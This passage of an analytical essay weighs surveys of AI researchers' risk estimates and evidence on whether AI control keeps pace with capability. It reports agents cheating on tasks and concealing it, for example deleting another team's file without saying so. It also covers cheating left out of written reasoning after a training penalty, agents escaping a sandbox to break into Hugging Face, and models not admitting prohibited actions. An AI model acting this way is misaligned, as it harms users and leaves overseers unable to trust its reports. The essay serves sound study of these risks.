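When survey respondents have to assume that strong AI will exist, doubt about capability can't lower their estimates of risk. AI Impacts has used this approach in its surveys of AI researchers. In one question, which Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* reproduces, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence "will at some point exist" and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. These range from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst.

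AI Impacts' best-known result comes from a 2023 survey in which it asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Half of them said 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts had invited roughly 20,000 researchers, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI. He declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who expect doom. If many others declined for the same reason, the survey would have missed some of the researchers with the lowest estimates.

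The half who answered below 5% could have doubted AI's capability or been confident that people can control it. Comparing each person's answers to the two questions would help distinguish these reasons, because only people who doubt AI's capability should give a much higher number when asked to assume that the machine exists.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a more recent survey that made a comparison of this kind, though only between groups' typical answers. Between 19 May and 10 June, the institute asked its standing panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Panellists answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

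| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

Slow progress reduces the risk by 2100 to a fifth of what it is under rapid progress. But even in the rapid scenario, the median expert gives a 90% chance that no such catastrophe happens. Doubt about capability can't explain the 90%, since the scenario already assumes AI as good as the best humans at nearly everything. Panellists must be relying on control, on resilience, or on the definition of catastrophe, which requires more than 800 million deaths and so excludes an AI that takes power but kills few people.

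Going from certain catastrophe to a 2% risk means dividing the risk by 50. Slow progress accounts for a factor of five, and all the other grounds together account for a factor of ten. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a large one. So for some panellists, slow progress helps mainly by giving people time to establish control.

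The slow scenario also involves fairly fast progress. In the longer description of it that the institute gave the panel in 2025, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and it writes literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student. Robots load dishwashers in some homes. Critics objected that this is already strong AI, while some panellists thought the scenario had already come true. In the scenario, AI rarely produces new solutions to difficult problems, and real AI has since gone beyond that.

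If the critics are right, the factor of five understates how much capability matters, because the risk would presumably be below 2% if AI stalled completely. The scenarios also end in 2030, and AI that is only an assistant by then could become dangerous in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, a few weeks earlier, the same panel gave a median probability of 80% that AGI will exist before 2100. Most panellists who imagined the slow world probably still expected dangerous AI later in the century, so their 2% partly reflects confidence in control or resilience.

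The panel behind these medians includes economists and policy researchers, not only AI scientists and people from industry. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the first report on the panel, found no systematic differences between these groups' beliefs. The medians are therefore a reasonable rough guide to what the panel's computer scientists think, though not to the views of the minority among them with very low estimates.

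### Skeptics who expected powerful AI

Three years earlier, in April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who considered an AI catastrophe very unlikely and 11 who were worried about one. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with each other, and the median skeptic put in 80 hours. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the resulting paper by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. It defines powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

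| Median forecast | Skeptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Implied risk if powerful AI arrives by 2100 | 0.13% | 23% |
| At least one very bad outcome from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The implied risks are the second row divided by the first (0.12% ÷ 90% and 20% ÷ 88%). The skeptics were slightly more confident than the worried experts that powerful AI was coming, but their implied risk was about 170 times lower. The division is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions and assumes that only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, but no reasonable correction would close a gap that large.

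Some of the skeptics doubted that AI would be capable enough to be dangerous even if it met the project's definition of powerful AI. They expected that a long tail of important tasks would still need humans, and they thought AI would have to operate well in the physical world before it could gain power there. Two said, much as LeCun does, that learning from text would bring only limited gains and that training on sensory data like a human's would change their minds. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% among the worried.

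Suppose the skeptics, like the worried experts, put the risk at 23% once truly dangerous AI exists. To reach 0.12% overall, they would have to give such AI only about a 0.5% chance of existing by 2100 (0.5% × 23% ≈ 0.12%). That would be very odd while giving a 90% chance to AI that beats people in nearly every economically relevant kind of thinking. Doubt about capability may well explain part of the gap, but most of it must have other causes.

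Some of the skepticism comes from confidence in control. Rosenberg and colleagues write that the skeptics tended to expect AI to stay safely under human control for a long time. Several expected AI to remain more like a tool than an agent, or thought human institutions and other AIs would restrain it. The 405-year gap between the displacement dates fits this explanation as well as it fits slow progress, since AI under human control does not displace anybody, however capable it is.

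Beliefs about humanity's resilience also seem to explain much of the disagreement. The very bad outcomes in the table include extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a severe fall in human well-being. The worried experts' estimate for these outcomes is less than five times the skeptics', while their estimate for existential catastrophe is 167 times as high. Over the next thousand years the two groups nearly agree, with the skeptics putting the chance of a very bad outcome at 30% and the worried experts at 40%. The skeptics were far from sure that AI would go well, but they thought most of the harm would come later and that humanity would survive it.

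One skeptic, whom the report calls James, gave all three reasons in one answer. He said that AGI or superintelligence would take longer to arrive than people think, would then take time to become misaligned, and would need a long time after that to kill all humans. He added that his view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. A survey that recorded only his estimate for 2100 would leave out both his reasons and his different view of later centuries.

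The project also asked which events before 2030 would change people's minds. The question expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside a laboratory. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance of happening, and would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if it did. A question about AI solving new mathematical problems did nothing to narrow the disagreement. If the skeptics had mainly doubted AI's intelligence, the mathematics question should have mattered more to them.

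The project is weak evidence about practitioners, however. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, generalists who have proved unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, and only two were domain experts. The worried group came through referrals from Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and from the effective altruism community. Estimates as small as 0.12% can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In another survey the institute published in 2023, the median answer for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents used percentages. When they gave odds instead, alongside examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was about one in 15 million. People who have spent 80 hours on a question are probably less suggestible, but the difference between 0.1% and 0.2% is still too small to read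 much into.

### Estimates that take better safeguards for granted

Another way to separate doubt about capability from confidence in control is to vary only the safeguards. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 AI experts conducted in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk over the next five years in two scenarios. In one, organisations and governments carry on as they are, and in the other they adopt pragmatic measures to reduce the risks.

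With business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With the measures in place, five remained above 10%, including AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons development or the ability to spread itself. The panel put the probability for that risk at 21.5% with business as usual, so the measures cut it by less than 54%. If these experts were optimistic about control, they based little of that optimism on measures that seemed practical in 2025.

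"Catastrophic" has a much lower threshold here than in the other surveys. An event qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI-driven event that causes either $100 billion in damage or at least 50 deaths, the median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050. The 21.5% is therefore very weak evidence about the probability of an existential catastrophe.

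Saeri and colleagues' design can identify people who expect new safeguards to help, but it can't show why others see little risk to begin with. This second limit matters more for low estimates. A capability skeptic would give low numbers in both scenarios because he expects no dangerous AI within five years. Someone who trusted the companies' existing practices would also give low numbers in both, because she thinks extra measures are unnecessary.

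### What researchers bring up themselves

The largest of these surveys, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), analysed 4,260 responses from people who had recently put AI papers online. The responses date from June and July 2024, and about three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The survey asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and had respondents answer in their own words. It did not ask for probabilities. Only 3% named existential risk, while the most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%).

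The 3% figure covers only people's top worry, and a person can put a substantial probability on extinction but worry more about something already happening. The result is compatible with AI Impacts' finding from the year before that half of researchers put the risk at 5% or more. The survey also counted related fears separately. Another 4% named alignment and control, and 1% named human disempowerment.

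O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. Their data fit that conclusion poorly, because 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI or ask for a date, so some of the 51% may think it is a century away. But many of these researchers evidently believed that very capable AI was coming and still worried most about something else.

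Among researchers who considered AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. This is some evidence that doubt about capability keeps people from worrying. Yet at least nine in ten of those who expected AGI worried more about something else. The survey does not show whether they trusted engineers, trusted humanity's resilience or had never thought about existential risk.

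In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down arguments about AI from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview series that has featured many AI researchers. The models sorted each speaker's premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly over forecasts and causal claims, and seldom over facts or values.

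Whether a claim is a forecast or a causal claim does not determine whether it concerns capability or control, as LeCun's interview shows. In the comparison with Yampolskiy, the two men agree about the current state of the technology and regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. LeCun also forecasts that a person's own AI assistant will be at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate that person. From this he infers that the assistant would block such attacks as a spam filter blocks junk mail, which would keep people safe from capable AI.

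The analysis suggests why capability skepticism may look more common in public than it is. Across all the topics in the interviews, speakers stated about 95% of their forecasts outright but left about a third of their causal claims unstated. So listeners usually hear when a speaker expects powerful AI, but more often have to guess why the speaker thinks it would or wouldn't escape control. Koçak and colleagues used models to fill in the missing premises, which works only if the speaker's argument was coherent.

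### A question that would separate the grounds

A survey could also use the questions that reveal why one person rates the risk as low. The main one would be: *If AI with dangerous capability existed by 2035, how likely is it that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100?* Respondents would also say how likely such AI is to exist by 2035. The survey could define dangerous capability by what a system can do, so that respondents have the same kind of system in mind. The institute's 2023 question about a system copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown would be a good start.

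Researchers could show some randomly chosen respondents 2028 or 2050 instead of 2035, to measure how much practitioners count on extra years to solve control. They could also ask all respondents to estimate how likely people would be to lose control of such a system, to separate controllability optimism from the resilience ground.

The surveyors would then have to publish the individual answers, with names removed, because averages can hide why each practitioner rates the risk as low. Of the two practitioners who each put the risk at 1%, one multiplied a 2% probability of dangerous capability by a 50% conditional risk, and the other multiplied 80% by 1.25%. Their average probability of dangerous capability is 41%, and their average conditional risk is about 26%. Multiplying those averages would give a risk of more than 10%, over ten times either practitioner's estimate.

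## Whether control has kept up with capability

A survey could count the practitioners who trust engineers to keep AI under control, but it couldn't show whether they are right to. That depends largely on whether control gets easier, stays about as hard or gets harder as AI becomes more capable. Each answer predicts something different about successive models:

- *Easier*: newer models break rules less often on the same test, fixes that worked on older models still work, and people can use the better models to prevent failures.
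- *Level*: the rate of misbehaviour shows no trend. The danger would still grow, because a more capable model can do more damage each time and companies give it more work.
- *Harder*: newer models misbehave more, or misbehave less only where people are looking. Fixes that worked on one model fail on the next.

A falling rate of detected misbehaviour could mean that a model has stopped misbehaving or that it has learned to hide it. These rates are hard to interpret without some idea of how much misbehaviour people miss.

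### Cheating from one model to the next

In early December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published tests of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

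OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. The gap shows that cheating is not an inevitable result of building capable agents, but it doesn't show a trend, because the two companies train their models differently. Comparisons between models from one developer are more useful for finding a trend. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is wide, from 1.2% to 7.8%, but well below the older model's rate.

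Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. That comparison is weaker, since Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models and its score may have more to do with its size than its age. Gemini 4 models also differ considerably from one another. Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and Neon in 8.0%, though Gray Swan's reports on the two are dated six days apart. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

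The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found no such improvement in July. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examines tests in which a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. The model may hack, but only within stated limits, and AISI counted any action outside them as cheating. All five models cheated some of the time without being prompted to. AISI saw no clear relation between cheating and capability, and concluded that much depends on how a developer trains a model.

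*最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 54 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 about one time in five.

| Test | Older or less capable model | Newer or more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Claude Opus 5: 14.1% | Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1% |
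| Gray Swan | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% | Gemini 4 models: 8.0% to 19.5% |
| AISI | GPT-5.4: 14.1% | GPT-5.5: 11.4%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6% |
| AISI | Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1% | Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8% |

Gray Swan's comparisons favour "easier" and AISI's favour "level". Neither set shows a developer's newer model clearly cheating more than its older one, so neither supports the simplest form of "harder". The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6% and the 1.1% that Gray Swan measured for GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't show progress, because the tests are different. A model that behaves well when it tidies a storage area may still cheat when it is stuck on a hard hacking problem.

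Even the improvement at Anthropic may not reduce the total harm. The cheating rate fell from 14.1% to 4.1%, a factor of about 3.4, so if companies gave the newer model four times as much work, it would cheat more often in total. AISI also warns that the consequences could grow with capability even at a constant rate, since more capable models may find ways to cheat that are more damaging and harder to detect.

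GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the lowest rate, is one of two models tested in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Researchers switched off the models' cyber safeguards and had them attack a simulated company network that had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved the test, which AISI considers the hardest of its kind that it has built. A model this capable needs to cheat far less often than its predecessors to be equally safe.

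### Misbehaviour that people miss

AISI's cheating rates are lower bounds because the language model it used to flag cheating in each run may have missed some. Staff checked this monitor against cases that people had found by hand, and simpler methods did worse. When AISI asked the tested models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited, they did not consistently admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. AISI does not assume the models meant to deceive anyone and thinks some may have misunderstood the rules.

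Reading the models' chains of thought did not solve the problem either. The models often wrote nothing about the cheating, and in other cases a model considered whether an action would count as cheating and then took it.

Training can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. Over the course of training, words associated with cheating became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

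If those signs fairly measure how much the model cheated, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent cheats roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model only by its written reasoning would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run, Google hid the model's thoughts from the training process, and talk of cheating stayed about constant. This makes it fairly clear that the penalty caused the silence.

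The run was small and wasn't part of any product, and Google cites it to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An optimist can fairly point out that the engineers found the mistake, measured it and drew the right lesson. But the result also shows that visible misbehaviour can fall while actual misbehaviour rises, which is what "harder" predicts. The optimist has to show that this isn't happening where rates have fallen. Gray Swan's figures are somewhat protected against this problem because they cover actions, such as deleting another team's file, that can be detected whatever the agent writes.

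Cheng adds a case in which nobody measured an ability in time. A model that can control what appears in its chain of thought could keep incriminating thoughts out of it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, but nobody knew when Google released it, because no benchmark for the ability existed yet, and people relied on reading its reasoning. It still scores higher than all current models, so the problem has not worsened with newer ones.

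The best news from Google is that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, according to Dragan and Popa. Sabotage is closer to a loss of control than ordinary cheating is. A test of this kind might give a model routine work on the software that monitors AI systems, with a chance to weaken that software unnoticed. A model with hidden aims would have a reason to do so, unlike one that was only doing its job. Argon did try to game its grading in rare cases during training.

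A clean result is more reassuring if there were many tests and the model did not recognise them as tests. If a model passes 300 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. A model that could tell tests from real work might behave well only in the tests. Still, pessimists expect a scheming model to attempt sabotage, and Google looked for sabotage and did not find it.

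### When agents work in teams

Companies increasingly have several agents work together, and a model that behaves well alone may not do so in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams for five of Anthropic's models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

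The researchers tested each program on 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. No program could meet both goals, because catching 27 of the sepsis cases costs at least $1,445 per patient on average, and the $1,000 limit allows treatment for only 14. The agents had to choose between saving lives and staying within the limit, and the researchers wanted to know whether a team would make the same choice as a single agent running on the same model.

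In each team, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. If this had been the only task, the results would be strong evidence that teams get harder to control as their members get more capable.

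The pattern was different in a second task, where the agents built a program that recommends news articles and had to balance attracting views against limiting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. When agents wrote consulting proposals in a further set of tasks, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 and generally smaller for newer models. Srinivasan and colleagues found no clear overall trend with capability. They point out that this is a hazard, because tests of a single agent don't show how a team will behave, and a team that does well on one task may do badly on the next.

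The researchers traced much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to notice that it would let patients die. Those that did notice were more likely to explain the problem away or treat it as somebody else's job. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, averaged over the models. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation worked much less well on the news task.

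None of the agents rebelled. Each mostly did its assigned part and left the rest alone, which is what developers usually want, since an agent that rewrites other people's work on its own initiative can also do harm. The result casts some doubt on the hope that obedient systems will be safe when combined, but it does not support the fear that AI systems will band together against people.

Many of the obvious remedies were unreliable. A group chat helped the two most capable models somewhat on the sepsis task. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. In the most effective remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and one coder became safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. This brought teams of all five models back to the level of single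 agents on the sepsis task. On the news task, teams came within a few points of single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind.

A written safety standard and a person with the power to enforce it are ordinary tools of safety engineering, of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor would trust. Both tools worked on the most capable model as well as on the weaker ones, as we would expect if control gets easier, or stays about as hard, as models become more capable. But the study covers only Anthropic's models, and a fix helps only the companies that adopt it.

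### Proofs that software is secure

Optimists also need evidence that better AI gives people better means of control. The best prospect is formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program has a certain property. This is extremely slow work for people. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. AI may be able to do such work much faster.

Because a computer checks the proof, nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. Even if Claude were lazy, mistaken or malicious, a false proof would fail the check. When one AI system reviews another's work, by contrast, the reviewer may share the other system's faults. A more capable model can prove more, and its proofs do not become harder to check. If AI systems run inside software with proven security properties, some of the vulnerabilities they might use to escape will be permanently removed.

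But each proof covers only the property that somebody chose to state, and LeCun's guardrails have the same weakness. A proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size does not cover larger inputs, and it does not prevent an administrator from giving an agent the wrong password.

Attackers also benefit from better AI. The network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into had been through a security review, and the defenders of a real network would have to close every route that such a model might find. A proof can close a route permanently, which gives defenders an advantage in the long run, but only in verified software. It is unclear whether proofs will spread faster than attacks improve.

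### Two readings of the July incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident has divided optimists and pessimists more sharply than any other, even though they mostly agree on what happened.

LeCun called this and similar incidents "totally preventable" in his *Fortune* interview (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He blamed the leaky sandboxes and poor human oversight, and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Jordan took much the same view in his interview with Cerf, saying OpenAI had been running "rather stupid experiments" in which it let the agents do whatever they wanted and encouraged them. He dismissed as science fiction the idea that the agents had become self-aware and were looking for a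 way to destroy humanity.

Others think the problem is in the systems themselves. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation, Stokel-Walker wrote of "a growing problem of control" in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. On this view, a better sandbox would have stopped the agents in July but left them just as ready to break the rules, and the next generation will be better at finding the gaps in its sandbox.

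AISI's July report contains evidence for both sides. It shows that LeCun's claim does not explain all such behavior, because the models broke the tests' explicit rules without any encouragement. In the most striking case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve, and the model kept trying until it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own systems. The attempt failed and did no damage, which AISI credits to the secure design of those systems. This is the kind of protection LeCun and Jordan expect from sound engineering.

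So they are probably right that the July incident was preventable. But that may mean only that competent engineers know how to stop such incidents, while the control factor depends on what companies actually do. OpenAI is one of the richest and most experienced developers in the world, and it did not prevent the break-in. If the reason was carelessness, an estimate of the control factor should assume that some companies will still be careless when dangerous AI arrives.

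Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of losing control of a dangerous system and a careless one has a 50% chance. If careful companies own four out of five such systems, the average chance is 10.8% (80% × 1% + 20% × 50%), nearly all of it from the careless companies. Better methods at the careful companies could lower the average only to 10%, while persuading the careless ones to use the existing methods would lower it to 1%. Optimists who say that the methods exist therefore also need to explain why everyone will use them.

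The best answer is that companies learn from embarrassing failures, as aircraft makers did. There are some signs of this. OpenAI's agents caused the July incident, and the four models that now cheat least in Gray Swan's tests are all OpenAI's. The company may have worked harder on the problem because of the incident, but its models may already have been good at those particular tasks. Jordan doesn't seem to expect quick learning, since he predicts further episodes. And companies can learn from a failure only if people notice it and survive it, as they did in July.

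### Systems that people can still check

Srinivasan and colleagues could measure how many patients a program would have let die because they knew which patients had sepsis. Google could count silent cheats because people could compare the solutions with the reasoning. AISI's researchers read through the runs behind its published capability results by hand. As far as they know, no model has cheated in those results without being caught, but they could have missed some cheats.

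AISI warns that its methods may become less effective as models improve. Checking for cheating already delays its results, and if AI keeps advancing rapidly, pressure to move fast may make thorough checks difficult. Cheating also makes capability harder to measure, and it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI would prefer that models be trained not to cheat, but it doubts this will be easy, because people reported such behaviour more than a year ago.

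The report singles out AI safety research as a field where cheating would be especially dangerous, because success there is so hard to verify. Leike wants to hand this work over to an automated researcher. A formal proof could still be checked no matter how clever its author was, but much of alignment research can't be written as a proof.

The evidence so far supports limited optimism. For systems whose work people can check, control has not clearly become harder, and in some respects it has become easier. Nobody has comparable data for systems whose work people can't check, and improving the current kind of test won't provide it, because an honest model and one whose cheating was never noticed would both score 0%.

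## Which view rests on technical expertise

Practitioners who rate the risk as low can point out that they have hands-on knowledge of AI systems, which many of the people who warn about them lack. That knowledge helps with only part of a risk estimate. An engineer who has trained fifty models knows a good deal about how training goes wrong, but she has never worked with a machine that could outwit her whole company, and she may know no more than her neighbours about how the government would respond to one.

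### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein approached expert intuition from opposite directions. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often picked a good plan without comparing it with any other. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition misleads people. As a young army psychologist, he felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, and he stayed sure after results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

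Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* in 2009, but they agreed on two conditions for reliable expert intuition. The environment has to be regular enough to contain reliable signs, and the expert needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care have both. Babies with a dangerous infection show subtle signs before the blood test turns positive, and the nurses soon find out whether they were right. People who pick shares have no such signs to learn, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that could predict it. Long-term political forecasters lack them too. In a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, highly educated specialists forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers.

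An expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, since correct and mistaken intuitions feel the same. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that intuitive expertise develops only under particular conditions.

Kahneman and Klein also think most professionals are expert in some parts of their work and not in others, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. People are most likely to be overconfident about their long-term judgments when they get very little feedback on them but plenty on short-term ones, because their short-term success makes them too sure of the rest. This describes machine learning rather well, since a practitioner learns within days whether a change to training worked but may wait thirty years to learn whether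 she was right about superintelligence.

These conditions apply to intuitive judgments, not to explicit arguments. Anyone can check the reasoning in Russell's coffee robot argument, and whether it is correct doesn't depend on Russell's experience building robots. Expertise matters when people have to take a judgment partly on trust, and an estimate such as 1% nearly always includes some judgments like that.

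### Five claims behind the two views

Doubt about capability and confidence in control each depend on several claims, and practitioners have had very different opportunities to learn about them.

| Claim | View that relies on it | Is the environment regular? | Is there prompt feedback? | Weight that practitioners' judgment deserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What present methods cannot do | Capability skepticism | Partly | Yes, often within months | Considerable for current failures, much less for permanent limits |
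| When new methods will arrive | Capability skepticism | No | No, it takes years or decades | Little |
| Whether people can control present systems | Controllability optimism | Mostly | Yes, unless models hide misbehaviour | The most |
| Whether people can control systems abler than their overseers | Controllability optimism | Nobody knows | Only for work that people can check | Very little |
| How governments and companies will respond | Controllability optimism and the resilience ground | Not over long periods | Slow and ambiguous | Little, except about a practitioner's own company |

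Practitioners watch current models fail every day, so they are well placed to judge what those models do badly. A claim that a method can *never* do something is much harder to support, because it is a prediction about systems nobody has built yet. The feedback practitioners get from current models may also be getting less reliable. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

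Practitioners have hardly any practice at predicting when new methods will arrive. LeCun is one of the few people alive who helped bring about a major change of method, the rise of neural networks, but one or two such changes are not enough to learn a pattern from. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey seem aware of the difficulty. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance of it arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047, so technical knowledge made little difference to the date.

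Practitioners have their best claim to expertise in controlling present systems. When Leike's colleagues found models acting against the people they worked for, the team changed the training data and could soon measure the result, so their situation was close to the nurses'.

Feedback can, however, teach the wrong lesson in what the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a *wicked* environment. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected them and made his hunches seem right. Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning was similarly misleading because it made cheating look rarer than it was.

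People have had almost no chance to practise overseeing systems more capable than themselves. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call existential risk a domain with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed assessing loss-of-control risk as a task for researchers. Work that can be checked is a partial exception. People can rely on Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis without reading it, which gives them some experience of using a system that is better than they are at mathematics, but no experience of supervising one that is better than they are at politics or at hiding its intentions.

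Leike's automated researcher would not avoid the problem, because AI also learns best from clear feedback. As Newsroom America notes, reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

In 2009, AAAI convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. According to Yampolskiy, its members were skeptical of both runaway self-improvement and any large-scale loss of control. They were distinguished researchers, but no AI system of the time could have planned a break-in, so their experience gave them little basis for judging systems that could.

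How governments and companies respond is largely a political question. In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Experts and superforecasters both gave it a 50% chance by 2030, and the median expert gave it 25% by 2028. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released them, but it came much closer than those forecasts would suggest. Some of the forecasters who expected a late restriction were still right on the narrow point that governments usually regulate how people use a technology, not its release.

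### The forecasting record

Unlike practitioners' other claims, their claims about what AI cannot do can be checked. The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters made predictions in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. By mid-2025, AI had done much better than either group expected. The figures below are the probabilities the two groups had given to what happened.

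| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
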